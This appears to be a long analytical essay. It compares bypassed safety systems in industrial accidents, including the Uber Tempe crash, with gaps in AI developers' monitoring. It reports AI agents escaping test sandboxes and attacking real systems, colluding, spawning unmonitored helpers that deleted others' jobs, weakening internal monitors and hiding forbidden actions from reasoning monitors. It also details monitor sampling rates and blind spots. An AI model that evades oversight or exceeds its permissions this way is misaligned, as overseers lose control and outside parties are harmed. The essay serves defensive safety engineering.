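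The U.S. Coast Guard (2011) investigated the Deepwater Horizon disaster jointly with the federal agency that regulated offshore drilling. It wrote that the failure to prevent the blowout set the disaster in motion, and that deficiencies on the rig, including bypassed gas alarms and automatic shutdowns, made matters worse (quoted in gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW*, 2011). gCaptain, a shipping news site, complained that many of the findings rested on what "might have happened".

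The inhibited alarm was at most a contributing factor, since a working alarm could not have kept gas in the well. An earlier alarm might have given some workers more time to escape, and an automatic shutdown of engines and electrical equipment might have removed the source of ignition.

### Tempe: emergency braking switched off by design

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 controlled by Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates transport accidents.

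The Volvo had left the factory with a system that warned of a collision ahead and braked automatically if the driver didn't respond. It could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It worked normally when a person drove the car, but it switched off whenever Uber's system took control. Volvo had made this possible, and the two companies gave the NTSB the same two reasons:

- Volvo's radar and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals.
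- The brakes had no rule for choosing between commands if both systems tried to brake.

Both problems were real, and leaving the Volvo system on without solving them could also have caused accidents. But Uber's arrangement reversed the Simplex design, because engaging the unproven controller turned off the established protection. American safety standards did not require automatic braking, so Uber did not violate them by disabling it.

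Uber's system therefore had to handle emergencies by itself, but its designers had made it wait one second before acting. They defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² each second. During the delay, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because false alarms could cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

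After the delay, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would still avoid the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even when braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the operator. The last column of this table shows when Volvo's system would have acted, according to a simulation.

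| Seconds before impact | Uber's system | Operator | Volvo's system, if active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg, classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down | |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down | |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down | |
| 2.5 | Predicts that the bicycle will stay in the next lane | Looking down | Warns the driver |
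| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", plans to steer around her | Looking down | Brakes at 1.4 |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency, starts the one-second delay | Looks up at about 1.0 | |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert, starts to slow gradually | Looking at the road | |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel | |

Uber's sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software did not predict where she was going. Whenever it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

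Removing the one-second delay alone would have achieved little, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 43 mph. By a rough calculation that ignores any lag in the brakes, immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph. With Uber's limit, the impact speed would have been about 35 mph even without the delay. After the crash, Uber raised the limit fourfold. With the new limit and no delay, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

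### What the factory system might have done

Volvo, not the NTSB, ran the simulations of its own system. Its engineers tested 20 versions of the event, varying Herzberg's walking speed and the angle at which she crossed. With no response from the driver, automatic braking slowed the car enough in 17 versions for her to walk out of its path. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

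The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. The car was travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's system could avoid or reduce collisions with pedestrians. But independent tests support the general conclusion. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. A Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology avoided a crossing adult at speeds of up to 37 mph in tests by Euro NCAP, a European safety programme.

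Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with Volvo's system left on. Uber's engineers had moved their radars to another frequency, worked with Volvo on a rule for which system should control the brakes, and removed the one-second delay. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, though its cars were now limited to 25 mph, where sudden braking is less dangerous. The technical solution to the original objections took about nine months, and Uber looked for it only after somebody had died.

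Uber also simulated the crash with software from September 2018. As Fortune (2019) reported, the company said the new version would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. We can learn little from this about the car that hit her, but it suggests that the factory system was not the only possible remedy.

### The operator as compensating measure

Volvo's braking was off and Uber's own emergency braking was restricted, so the main protection was the person in the driver's seat. Uber had instructed her to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot above the brake, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB found that she had looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

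An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, enough to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. The NTSB still treated the Uber driver's distraction as a predictable result of the job. People are poor at watching an automated system for failures, and they get worse as the system gets more reliable, because they learn to stop looking when nothing goes wrong for long periods. By March 2018, Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

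Uber had also weakened this protection. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried a second person who recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave this task to the driver through a tablet, which allowed it to put more cars on the road with the same staff. The second person could also have spotted a danger or noticed the driver using a phone, and the tablet gave the driver another reason to look away from the road. General Motors' Cruise used two people in each car, according to Fortune.

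Every car had a camera facing the driver so that Uber could check whether its operators were paying attention, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they still caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. It treated the cases as individual misconduct, although finding 18 from so few checks was good evidence that the compensating measure itself was unreliable. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

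The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing. It addressed the disabled Volvo braking in its findings rather than in the probable cause statement, concluding that Uber had increased the risk by removing a layer of redundancy without fully replacing it.

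This ranking is debatable because it can depend on whether the aim is to find the most blameworthy act or the most effective fix. The NTSB gave the most weight to a chain of events that began with the operator's distraction, but the simulations suggest that automatic braking would probably have saved Herzberg even with nobody watching the road.

### How the protection came to be missing

These five accidents show several ways protection was lost, and most involved more than one. They can't show how often a bypass leads to harm, because nobody has counted the bypasses that ended without incident.

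| Accident | How long the protection was out | Likely effect of having it |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | About two days | Less confusion, much the same damage |
| Buncefield | Since a test of the switch | No overflow |
| Chernobyl | About 11 hours for emergency cooling | Little, according to INSAG-7 |
| Deepwater Horizon | Many months, by Williams's account | The same blowout, perhaps fewer deaths |
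| Tempe | Whenever Uber's system was driving | Probably no collision, or a much slower one |

At Three Mile Island and Buncefield, staff failed to restore protection after a test. Nobody had decided to run without it, so nobody assessed the risk, set a time limit or arranged a substitute. The usual formulas for the probability of failure on demand (PFD) don't include this mistake. Suppose one test in 100 leaves a level switch disabled until the next test. This adds about 0.01 to the PFD, which more than triples the 0.0044 calculated earlier for a switch tested yearly. Testing more often doesn't reduce the added 0.01, because the switch is still disabled for one interval in every 100. Only checking that the switch is back in service reduces it, and the routine test at Buncefield could not show whether it was.

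On Deepwater Horizon and in Uber's cars, a bypass became the normal way of working. The people responsible had sensible reasons, since false alarms exhaust a crew and two systems sending conflicting brake commands are dangerous. They benefited from the bypass every day and saw no harm until the protection was needed, so each uneventful month could look like evidence that they could do without it. Staff at Buncefield came to treat a sticking gauge as normal in the same way, though nobody had deliberately bypassed it. At Chernobyl, operators disconnected the emergency cooling for a planned test, but the bypass lasted much longer than planned after a request from the grid, and nobody made a new decision about the risk.

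A bypass can also be invisible to the people who rely on the protection. On Deepwater Horizon, the control panel could show a fire to the officers on the bridge, but the alarm meant to wake workers in their cabins would not sound. At Three Mile Island, a tag covered the warning light in the control room. Buncefield's control room had no indication that the high-level switch was not working. Uber's operators knew they had to take over in an emergency, but the car did not alert them when it detected one and suppressed braking. Modern rules on displays, time limits and testing after repair address several of these failures, but a display helps only if the person who would act on it sees it.

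In Tempe, Uber relied on one operator's attention to compensate for the disabled protection. The officers on the Deepwater Horizon's bridge and the Buncefield staff who used alarm clocks had similar roles. An operator who watches a tank gauge during an occasional bypass may have 20 minutes to notice a rising level. Uber's operator had to keep watch on every shift, with a phone within reach and only a few seconds to notice a hazard. Uber later put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

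## AI monitors that were switched off or never ran

AI developers take monitors out of service for some of the same reasons as plant operators, and lose track of them in some of the same ways. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic unknowingly failed to run its biological weapons classifiers on a large stream of traffic. In the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into real computer systems during tests for which people had deliberately removed the safeguards.

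Most of what outsiders know about these cases comes from the companies involved. The fullest account is the Risk Report Anthropic published on 14 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, no rival has published anything comparable about its safeguards. Anthropic's list of failures is long partly because Anthropic disclosed them, and other developers may have similar gaps that nobody has found.

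### Which monitors run on which traffic

When a customer uses one of Anthropic's stronger models, classifiers scan the request and the reply in real time and can block either. Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists such classifiers among the company's protections against chemical and biological weapons. Other classifiers look for prohibited cyber activity, such as writing malware. Weaker models get less protection. In February, the measures for Claude Sonnet 4 included channels for reporting vulnerabilities and training the model to refuse harmful requests.

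Anthropic (2026) describes an October 2024 plan to use a cascade of two models for offline review. Offline review can also compare requests that look harmless on their own. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says Anthropic caught several attacks on its customers only by looking across many requests over time. Such comparisons require stored records, so they do not cover customers whose data Anthropic does not keep. Anthropic is moving towards 30-day data retention for its most capable models.

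Agents working inside Anthropic have different monitors. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes sandboxes (isolated computing environments) or live classifiers for the most autonomous agents, and automated review of infrastructure code changes before they take effect. Two offline monitors, both language models, then read samples of what the agents did. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the sampling rates from the August report. In this table, a tool call is an instruction from the agent to other software.

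| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with written reasoning, from the most common agent software | Reply only | All |
| Other replies with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Reply only | 5% |
| Tool calls that might have a serious effect, from the most common coding agents | Request and reply | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Request and reply | 0.2% |
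| All traffic | Request and reply | A further 0.02%, not consistently |

The monitor that reads both requests and replies also checks everything the reply-only monitor flags. These rates apply to most internal users.

At a sampling rate of 0.2 per cent, a single harmful step has a one in 500 chance of reaching the monitor. If the software samples each step independently, it picks up at least one step from 18 per cent of harmful 100-step runs and 86 per cent of harmful 1,000-step runs. Sampling is therefore fairly good at finding long campaigns but nearly useless against a single bad command. Even in a long run, the step that reaches the monitor may look harmless.

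Further software filters out false alarms, and researchers read about 50 agent records a week. According to thezvi, the filtering cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the cases tested it also discards most of the correct alarms. In February and March, a staff member at METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic has fixed some of them.

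*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything about their offline monitoring. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every record that employees had flagged independently. This is weak evidence that the monitor catches subtle cases if employees notice only the obvious ones. The centre also criticised Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flagged simulated attacks, but not how many of those attacks reached a human reader. The filtering results that thezvi describes partly address that criticism.

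### Declared reasons for an exemption

Developers give four main reasons for running a model without one of its usual monitors:

- **Capability tests.** A classifier that blocks help with cyberattacks also prevents a tester from finding out how much help the model could give. Anthropic therefore gives cyber evaluators models with reduced safeguards.
- **Vetted users.** People who defend computer systems need to examine attacks. Anthropic offers qualifying security professionals three tiers of access with reduced blocking classifiers. It also offers Claude Mythos 5 by invitation. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, this is the same trained model as Fable 5 with narrower classifier coverage.
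- **Internal research.** Staff who work on safeguards have to send harmful requests to see what happens, so Anthropic's systems have a setting for internal use that turns the blocking off. Some internal work other than coding is also outside offline monitoring, though Anthropic logs most of it.
- **Unattended work.** A coding agent normally asks a person before it runs a risky command. In some modes it acts without asking, so that it can work for hours without interruption. The person was a monitor, and the mode removes that monitor.

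In its 2024 plan, Anthropic called vetting users a "compensating control", another name for a compensating measure. The company would judge how trustworthy a partner was and how beneficial the work would be. Vetting addresses the risk of a dishonest customer, but it doesn't help if somebody steals an honest customer's password. Anthropic says it has seen attackers use compromised accounts against the customers who own them.

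An attacker can also redirect an exempt agent that browses the internet by hiding instructions in a web page, a trick called prompt injection. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* considers whether an attacker could use an exempt agent in this way to get help with a biological weapon, and rates serious help by this route as extremely unlikely. One argument in the report is that anyone who could reliably hijack agents would already be doing so to get free computing for ordinary work, and no large operation of that kind has come to light. This is some evidence against large-scale hijacking, but a single attacker with one target would leave much less trace.

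Sampling, which developers use to save computing, also exempts traffic from monitoring, and it needs no special request. If a developer runs a monitor on 0.2 per cent of a type of traffic, that monitor does not check the other 99.8 per cent.

### Eleven months without the biology classifiers

Developers pay people to talk to their models and judge the answers, then use these judgements in training. Anthropic reaches most of these workers through outside vendors. In May 2025, it deployed its first models with classifiers meant to block content about biological weapons. From then until April 2026, those classifiers ran on none of the traffic through its human-feedback platforms. The Next Web, citing the August report, wrote that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The great majority could hold open-ended conversations, which gave them far more freedom than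 rating a fixed set of answers.

The cause was a setting meant only for internal use (internal testing, according to another blog, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*). On the feedback platforms, the setting turned off both the blocking and the log of what the classifiers would have flagged. No dangerous request could appear in any review queue, so an empty queue did not show that no dangerous requests had been made. In the terms used for level switches, this was a hidden dangerous failure, and the protection and the log that could have revealed it failed from the same cause.

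The vendors' vetting did not make up for the loss. The August report admits that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 appears to be the lower of Anthropic's two levels of concern about such weapons, covering people with limited resources. A footnote adds that before April 2026 such a person could probably have been hired, and that a job testing the model's defences would have been enough.

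After discovering the gap, Anthropic instructed a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, to look for harmful biology in every message that people had sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk:

| Source of the flagged conversations | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not reported |
| Contractors paid to attack the model | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
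| Everyone else | 62 | All |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that could serve both good and bad purposes. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short, while it argues that serious help with a biological weapon would take weeks of sustained work.

The review is good evidence about the 62 conversations but weaker evidence about the 378, assuming that the 30 came from that group. A random sample of 30 with no concerning conversations is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with about 34 concerning conversations among the 378. The footnote's imagined attacker would also have worked in this group, where harmful requests were part of the job and would not have stood out. The result also depends on Sonnet 5's miss rate, and because the search covered what people typed,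 it might have missed a harmless-sounding question with a dangerous answer.

The gap changed one of Anthropic's published risk ratings. In February 2026, nine months into it, Anthropic had rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". Among the protections supporting that rating, the February report listed the manual vetting of users who were exempt from the classifiers. About 50,000 people were exempt at the time, and Anthropic had vetted none of them. The August report says that its predecessor did not consider the feedback platforms at all, and it corrects the February rating to "low". (Anthropic also raised its rating for misaligned behaviour by its models from very low to low, but it gave a different reason, the incidents in cybersecurity tests.)

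Measuring the classifiers' miss rate could not have exposed the gap, because this traffic was exempt. Anthropic concluded that other unknown gaps of this kind had become more likely. After the period covered by the August report, staff discovered one in a different system. Filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of training data had been misconfigured for several generations of models without anyone noticing.

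In April 2026, Anthropic learned of a separate breach on the same platforms from an outside tip. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no blocking biology classifiers. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access had already been open for several weeks.

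### Agents outside the monitoring

The August report also describes agents that no monitor covered because of a combination of exemptions. An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The company did not log this employee's use of AI, and offline monitoring did not cover it. Following old instructions that nobody had revised, the agent started other agents for parts of the work in the mode that skips permission checks. These agents were not monitored either.

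Staff found out when one of the agents deleted a large number of other people's jobs, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The lack of a record made the event harder to prevent and to learn from.

Each exemption could have seemed reasonable on its own. Someone who approves unattended work may assume that offline monitoring will catch a bad command, while someone who exempts one employee from monitoring may assume that the agent still asks before doing anything drastic. The danger came from combining the exemptions, as with overlapping outages at a reactor. Anthropic says it now has controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping permission checks. When it published the report, offline monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of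 the sensitive computers. By the end of August, the company had extended offline monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use.

### OpenAI's evaluation of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI evaluated its agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks. It left its production classifiers off to measure the models' full capability and relied on isolation to compensate. An alert in June had not stopped the run.

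The isolation failed, and between 11 and 13 July agents from the evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR examined the agents' records and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them.

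This bypass was well run in some respects, since OpenAI had a clear reason for it, knew about it and had arranged a substitute. But with the classifiers off for the whole evaluation, the chance of an unwanted attack getting out was the chance that the isolation would fail. Protection was also needed far more often than in ordinary use, because OpenAI had instructed capable agents to find ways into computer systems. An alert could have added a second layer only if it had triggered a protective action, and a level switch wired to a lamp instead of a valve has the same limitation.

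OpenAI has since made claims about what its production safeguards and later monitoring would have caught, but these are the company's own claims about hypothetical events. Running a classifier over saved records is useful for checking whether it flags a particular step, but it can't show what several hundred agents would have tried after the first block. Monitoring developed after an incident also has an unfair advantage in detecting that incident, because its designers know what to look for.

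### Outside tests with reduced safeguards

Anthropic began searching the records of its own evaluations on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without cyber safeguards, as intended, but an outside evaluator's environment had an internet connection that should have been closed. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, notes that the earliest incident dated from April and went undetected for about three months, and argues that nothing suggests Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught these incidents.

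Anthropic admits that its monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by outsiders, because it generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. It had also relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

The UK's AI Security Institute gave the models internet access on purpose. Between 25 and 28 July it ran one challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs a model acted against real targets on the internet without permission, for a total of 19 actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Both models had their cyber classifiers off. About one run in twelve therefore needed a safety system to step in, which is a very high demand rate, though it applies to this one challenge and not to cyber tests in general.

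Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models after the incidents. On 31 August it announced that they had resumed, and it published the conditions that it had asked every organisation testing such models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept:

- **Isolation.** By default the test runs in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model itself. The evaluator checks this before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its limits.
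- **Checks beforehand.** The model under test first looks for weaknesses in the sandbox and tries to get out, without internet access and under close human supervision. The evaluator also confirms that the task is solvable, because agents faced with an impossible task often look for a way around it.
- **Stated limits.** Every prompt lists the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries.
- **Live monitoring.** A monitor that knows these limits follows the model's reasoning, actions and network activity. If the model exceeds them, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

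The limits have to be written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because an instruction still applies if somebody leaves a connection open. Before the July incidents, the prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, which was false. A false description can make a model misread everything that follows, and Anthropic thinks this one may have led the models to doubt that the systems they found were real. In one incident, Mythos 5 correctly wrote that a step would be a real attack if the environment was real, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation.

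Checking the isolation before every evaluation is a proof test that directly addresses the misconfiguration that caused the July incidents, but it might not reveal an unknown flaw. Anthropic notes that cyber evaluations reward persistence and run many thousands of times, which makes small probabilities matter. If a sandbox had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in each run, and runs were independent, the chance of at least one failure in 5,000 runs would be about 40 per cent. A real flaw would probably be worse, because once it exists, the model can find it in any later run.

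The live monitor is therefore the most important addition, because it is a second layer that works differently from the sandbox and can end a run during an attack. In many cases it is probably a language model, so it may share blind spots with the model it monitors. Anthropic has also built a classifier for its own evaluations that blocks an escape attempt before the command runs, then ends the task and alerts a person.

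Anthropic asks its partners to commit to these four conditions but has not described how it checks that they comply. None sets an end date for a partner's access to the less protected model. The conditions also don't cover ordinary partners who use Mythos 5 for defensive work without cyber safeguards. Anthropic said in August that it was still preparing practices for those partners.

### Who controls the monitor's settings

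In several of these cases, the AI system could affect whether it was monitored. The agent that started unmonitored helpers also set their permissions. According to the August report, Anthropic's offline monitoring can be disabled in some simple ways. Anthropic withheld the details from the public version, and says its models did not mention these weaknesses when asked to guess the most important ones. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened parts of an internal system meant to detect misbehaviour, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

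A monitored system should not control its monitor's settings. Keeping an AI agent's monitor settings under an account that the agent cannot use is the equivalent of a plant's separately wired bypass key. An agent that starts other agents should pass on its own monitoring to them, with no power to reduce it. If the agent needs an exemption, it should have to ask a person, and the request should leave a record that the agent cannot edit.

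This protects against mistakes as well as bad intentions. An agent following an outdated instruction can remove a monitor as completely as one trying to avoid being caught, and the developer can block either without knowing the agent's motive.

Full separation is hard when agents write the software. According to The Next Web, Claude now writes a large majority of the code added to Anthropic's production systems. Some of that code will eventually affect the monitors. Anthropic has another model (Claude Opus 4.8 in the August report) review code changes, but a reviewer from the same family of models may overlook the same things as the author. Changes to monitoring code are a small part of the total, so a company could require a person to approve them even if it can't do that for everything else.

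A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can run on all traffic, with correct and separate settings, and still lose part of its value because training can make that reasoning less informative. If a model earns rewards partly for how its reasoning looks, it may learn to write reasoning that looks harmless. Anthropic tries to keep reasoning out of reward calculations but has repeatedly found leaks. By the August report's estimates, which thezvi quotes, reasoning leaked in 0.2 per cent of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.1 per cent for Mythos Preview. In tests where a monitor could read the reasoning, Mythos Preview was noticeably better at hiding forbidden actions, according to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*.

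### The cases as bypasses

The conditions that plants set for a maintenance bypass also separate the AI cases quite sharply.

| Case | Declared? | Time-limited? | Visible? | Compensating measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's feedback traffic | No | No, it lasted eleven months | No, the log was off too | Vetting by vendors, often weak |
| Anthropic's unmonitored agents | Only in part | No limit reported | Not until jobs disappeared | None reported |
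| OpenAI's July evaluation | Yes | Tied to the evaluation | Yes, within OpenAI | Isolation, which failed |
| Outside tests of Claude with an open connection | Yes | Tied to each evaluation | The missing safeguards were, the connection was not | Configuration of the environment, which failed |
| Outside tests under the August conditions | Yes | Tied to each evaluation, but access has no stated end | Yes | Isolation, prior checks, stated limits and a live monitor |

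The gap in the feedback traffic has the worst entries in the table but no known victim, while the declared bypasses ended in attacks on real organisations. This is probably because of how often a monitor was needed. Very few of the 50,000 contractors can have wanted a biological weapon, whereas a cyber evaluation asks for dangerous behaviour in every run. A developer would worry most about the feedback gap if they looked only at the paperwork, and would ignore it if they looked only at past harm. But a single serious attempt by a contractor would have gone unrecorded and could have done far more damage than a break-in.

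The visible bypasses were also easier to correct. OpenAI knew which safeguards it had turned off, and Anthropic knew who its testers were, so it could write new conditions for them within weeks. Nobody could put a time limit on the feedback gap or compensate for it until someone discovered it.

### What testing does and doesn't justify

There is a strong argument for running some tests with safeguards off. If a classifier blocks every attack request, the test gives almost no information about the model behind it. But someone who steals the model or finds a way around the classifier can use the model without that protection. A developer has to know what the model could do for such people when deciding whether to release it and with which protections. Such tests have affected decisions. Evaluations before release showed that Mythos 5 was a considerable advance in offensive cyber capability,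 and Anthropic kept it from general release until stronger safeguards were ready.

The argument justifies turning off only the monitor that interferes with the measurement, and only while the measurement runs. The log can stay on because it does not block anything. A monitor that watches for activity outside the permitted targets can also stay on, because it leaves the agent free to attack the targets inside the test. The argument does not apply to people who are not running the test, such as the contractors who inherited a setting intended for staff.

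Even this monitor can distort test results. If it stops an agent that was exploring aggressively but within its limits, the model will look less capable than it is. An agent that detects the monitor may also behave more cautiously than it would elsewhere. Testers can deal with the first problem by reviewing the stopped runs and repeating those that the monitor ended by mistake. The threshold can be very cautious, because a false alarm here takes some computing and a few hours of a tester's time, which is much less serious than a classifier wrongly refusing a paying customer.

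The second effect is a bigger problem in training than in testing, because a model in training could learn to evade the monitor if doing so might bring higher rewards. Anthropic therefore modified its escape classifier before using it in training. It also kept some high-risk training environments paused until staff had reviewed them by hand or a newer classifier version was ready.

Some capabilities may be impossible to test realistically without the open internet. That is a reason to build a better imitation of it, or to wait until testers can reliably stop a run. Testing on the open internet would still put outside organisations at risk of attack by the agent, and nobody has asked for their consent.

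## How monitors and their bypasses are tested and approved

A single forbidden request sent through Anthropic's feedback platforms in May 2025 would probably have shown that the biology classifiers were not running there. Plants run proof tests to find such faults. But a proof test finds only the kinds of failure it exercises, and the formulas so far have assumed it finds them all.

### Tests that find only some failures

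A technician can test a float switch by lifting its lever. This checks the wiring, the logic and the valve, but not whether the float has a leak and would sink in rising petrol. A test's coverage is the share of hidden failures it finds. The rest stay hidden until an overhaul, when somebody takes the switch apart or replaces it.

With L as the rate of hidden dangerous failures, T as the time between tests and K as the time between overhauls, the average PFD is approximately

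CLT/2 + (1 − C)LK/2

The first term is the earlier formula, applied to the failures that the test can find. The second applies the same formula to the rest, with the overhaul as their only test. For the usual level switch (L = 10⁻⁶ per hour), with an overhaul every ten years:

| Coverage | PFD with yearly tests | PFD with monthly tests |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 99% | 4.8 × 10⁻³ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
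| 90% | 8.3 × 10⁻³ | 4.7 × 10⁻³ |
| 70% | 1.6 × 10⁻² | 1.3 × 10⁻² |

If a yearly test finds only 90 per cent of failures, the PFD is nearly double what it would be with a perfect test. Testing monthly instead reduces that PFD by less than half, because more than half of it comes from failures the test cannot find. With yearly tests, the switch no longer meets SIL 2 if coverage is below about 86 per cent. The effect is larger for a 1oo2 pair, because both switches can have undiscovered failures for years. Even without common-cause failures, the pair's PFD roughly triples, from 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ to about 8.2 × 10⁻⁵.

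The engineer's test of the new reviewing model had poor coverage because sending a dangerous command straight to the model could not reveal a lost connection to the agent. AI systems also have no scheduled overhaul, so a fault that the tests miss can last until something goes wrong and somebody notices. For example, Anthropic took 72 days to detect that one of its models had sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at a security company.

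### Probes, heartbeats and matching records

The company with the server agent can test a whole channel with a probe, a command known to be dangerous that enters by the same route as the agent's real commands. The probe should target a decoy database, so nobody loses data if the monitors miss it. The test succeeds only if the software holds the command and the on-duty engineer's phone rings.

Every route needs its own probe, including the routes used by helper agents, scheduled jobs and outside platforms. One obvious probe per route is enough to find a broken connection, because a disconnected monitor misses everything.

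If a fault silently disconnects the reviewing model about once a year, then by the LT/2 formula the agent runs without this monitor 4 per cent of the time with monthly probes, 0.14 per cent with daily probes and 0.006 per cent with hourly probes. Unlike the test of a level switch, a probe doesn't take the monitor out of service, so there is little reason to run it less often than every hour.

Monitors that read only a sample of traffic are harder to test with probes. If an offline monitor reads 0.2 per cent of a type of traffic, it will probably miss any given probe. The company would need to send about 1,500 probes for a 95 per cent chance that the monitor reads at least one. Forcing the software to select the probe requires fewer probes, but then the test no longer covers the sampling.

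A heartbeat is a signal that a monitor sends at fixed intervals to show that it is running. If the signal stops, the operator finds out within a minute or so. But a monitor can keep sending heartbeats while it receives no commands, or while it gives every command a low score. The signal is more useful if it includes the time of the last command the monitor scored, at least on a busy system.

Reconciliation compares the commands that ran with the commands that a monitor checked. The servers log every command with an identifier, and the monitor logs its verdict under the same identifier. Any command without a verdict went unchecked. This comparison finds unchecked commands even on routes that nobody thought to probe. If an agent ran 50,000 commands in a day and the monitor logged 49,900 verdicts, somebody should look up the other 100, which may all come from one forgotten helper.

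The two records must come from separate sources. On Anthropic's feedback platforms, comparing the number of blocks with the billing system's count of requests would have shown that the classifiers were off. Comparing it with the classifiers' own log would not have, because that log was off too. The TechRadar article recommends using the log of the system that receives the agent's actions, because the agent does not write it.

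When a monitor checks only a sample of commands, the operator compares the number of checks with the number expected. A 5 per cent sample of 50,000 commands should contain about 2,500, give or take 100, so a count of 2,100 would suggest that some traffic is missing.

OpenAI uses random sampling to test the first layer of its monitoring, which consists of activation probes (unrelated to test probes), like the first stage of Anthropic's cascade. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* reports that the next layer also reviews a random 5 per cent of the activity the first layer passes. Suppose the first layer passes a million exchanges and reviewers find three harmful ones among the 50,000 sampled. Then about 60 harmful exchanges probably got past the first layer, though with so few cases the true number could be from 12 to 175, or higher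 if the reviewers also missed some.

Frontier training runs and OpenAI's internal coding traffic skip the first layer and go directly to the second. This exemption is harmless because it sends all of that traffic to a more thorough monitor.

### When an agent edits the test

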